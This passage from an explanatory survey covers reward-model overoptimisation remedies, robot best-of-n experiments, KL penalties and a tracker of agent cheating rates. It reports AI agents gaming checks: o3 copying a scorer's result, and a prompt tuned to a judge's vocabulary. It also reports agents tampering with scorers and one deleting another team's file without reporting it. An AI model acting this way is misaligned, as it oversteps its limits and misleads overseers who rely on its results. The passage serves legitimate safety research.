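Another remedy is to add random noise to the scores before picking the highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) uses this method to protect the people whose preferences trained the reward model, since the model's choices can leak information about them. With Gumbel noise, the procedure is mathematically identical to soft best-of-n, and $\beta$ is the scale of the noise. The same noise can therefore protect privacy and hedge against errors in the proxy.

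Jain and colleagues drew 4,096 responses per problem from a small Phi-3 model and measured the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response. They also ran an earlier method that discards low-scoring responses and limits chi-squared divergence from the base model. The table shows four of their twelve combinations of benchmark and reward model.

| Benchmark and reward model | Best-of-n | With Gumbel noise | With chi-squared limit, no noise |
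|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Oasst | −5.2% | +0.3% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama | +7.6% | +6.9% | +7.6% |
| MMLU, Llama | −12.7% | +1.9% | +4.7% |
| MMLU, Armo | +8.4% | +3.4% | +8.2% |

Best-of-n did worse than a single response in four of the twelve combinations, and noise prevented this every time. But noise lowered the average result in seven of the other eight, where the reward model was good enough for hard selection to help. The chi-squared limit did better than noise in all twelve, and either beat best-of-n or came within 0.2 points of it. The comparison somewhat favours the limits, because 4,096 samples is well past the point where best-of-n peaks with a weak reward model. Yu and colleagues point out that in earlier tests the chi-squared method did not easily beat best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$.

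In theory, the ideal noise scale is the reward model's typical error divided by the square root of a measure of how rarely the base model produces good responses. Designers usually don't know either quantity.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, instead pool several models. They raise the probability that each model gives to a response to a power that reflects how far to trust that model, then multiply the results. They fit these powers on 200 problems with known answers. A power can be negative, because a model that is reliably wrong is still informative.

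They pooled four language models on GSM8K. One model wrote up to 200 candidate answers and the pool chose among them.

| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Best of the best-of-n baselines | Pool, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

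The gains over the best baseline are small, and they disappear for the strongest model. Since Phi-3.5-mini was in the pool throughout, a developer could have got better answers by using it alone. Pooling also depends on the models making different mistakes. In a simplified case that Wang and colleagues solve, any number of equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth no more than two independent ones.

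All of these remedies need information that the proxy doesn't supply:

| Remedy | What the designer needs besides the proxy |
|---|---|
| Tuning $n$ or $\beta$ (Khalaf and colleagues) | True rewards for a sample of responses |
| Penalty on unfamiliar responses (Yu and colleagues) | Typical prompts and responses, and some correct answers to set the weight |
| Noise (Jain and colleagues) | The proxy's typical error and how often the base model gives good responses |
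| Pooled models (Wang and colleagues) | Several models with different faults, and a few hundred correct answers |

Many of these experiments use school mathematics, perhaps because correct answers are easy to obtain there, whereas they are harder to obtain for questions such as whether advice is honest or a plan is safe. The experiments also measure average accuracy or average reward, so the settings that perform best may be far too loose to prevent rare disasters.

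### The same problem in robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. The model takes in camera images and an instruction and proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicts the result of each sequence and scores it for safety and progress. The robot carries out the best-scoring sequence for five steps, and then the process repeats. The researchers deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator, so that it either misplaced objects by about 10 centimetres or made the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

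Across 60 task cases with ten attempts each, using a faulty simulator to choose among 75 candidates, instead of taking the first, raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. More selection with the faulty simulator helped on average but did harm in some cases. When the task was to hand over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. When it was to place a banana, violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. The researchers picked these two cases because they show the effect clearly, and each rests on ten attempts per setting.

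Refusing every action that the simulator predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues tried this on saved decisions, the number of unsafe actions that passed this check rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unsafe action that the simulator predicts to be safe.

Soft selection helped a little.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, top score | Violations, soft selection |
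|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each row uses a different degree of softness, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. The researchers compared the settings on the same attempts they report, so a designer who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less. They call soft selection a modest mitigation. Refitting the balance between safety and progress worked very well in one group of tasks, but made all the results worse when the simulated arm responded too weakly.

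The cap on harm also loosens with each successive choice here. A robot that chooses among 75 candidates 40 times in one attempt can make a particular sequence of actions up to about $10^{75}$ times more likely.

### Weak KL penalties and moving reference models

Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check, and researchers train some of them with a very weak KL penalty or none. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a coefficient of 0.001 as common, and *The Choice of Divergence* covers models trained without a penalty. These papers don't establish what the leading laboratories do now.

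A developer who trains in stages can also reset the reference model, replacing it with the latest version of the policy. This changes what the penalty limits. If each stage of training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales them. After $k$ stages with the same reward, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,\hat r(y)/\beta},$$

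which is where a single stage with a coefficient of $\beta/k$ would have ended. Among the 1,000 plans, with $\beta = 1$ and an exploit that scores 2, the chance of the exploit is 0.43% after one stage, 6% after three, 43% after five and 99.5% after ten. As with repeated rounds of quantilizing, each stage stays fairly close to the one before, but nothing limits the total distance from the original model.

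Dropping the penalty is reasonable if the checker is right about every answer. But a program that checks answers is still a proxy, and o3 exploited one by copying the scorer's own result. A typical penalty probably would not have prevented this, because at a coefficient of 0.001 a small advantage in reward outweighs almost any prior. Even a strict limit can allow an exploit, as it did with the silent teacher.

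A KL penalty in training also doesn't constrain a developer who improves a system by rewriting its prompt. Wahi describes a system that looks for defects and explains its findings to another model, which judges the explanations. A revised prompt that adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but didn't improve the system's precision at identifying defects. Developers can read a prompt more easily than a change to billions of parameters. But limiting the length of an edit doesn't limit its effect, since one line can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

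Wahi also argues that distance from the base policy can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are to proxy exploitation. A policy can move far from the base in directions where the proxy is accurate, while a small move may favour an exploit that the base model already produces fairly often.

### How often agents cheat now

In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that includes one for reward hacking. In that test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB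 file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

The rates differ enormously between models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
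| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate matters for an agent that works all day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan says it aims for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet such temptations many times a day in ordinary work. Measured rates can also be too low. The AI Security Institute treats the rates from its cyber tests as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

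Gray Swan's results don't test quantilization, distribution matching or impact penalties. The tracker compares finished models that differ in size, training data, rewards and much else, so neither GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate nor Gemini 3.8 Flash's high one is evidence about whether limits on optimisation work. Testing a limit would require training copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the limit at different strengths, and counting how often each copy cheats.
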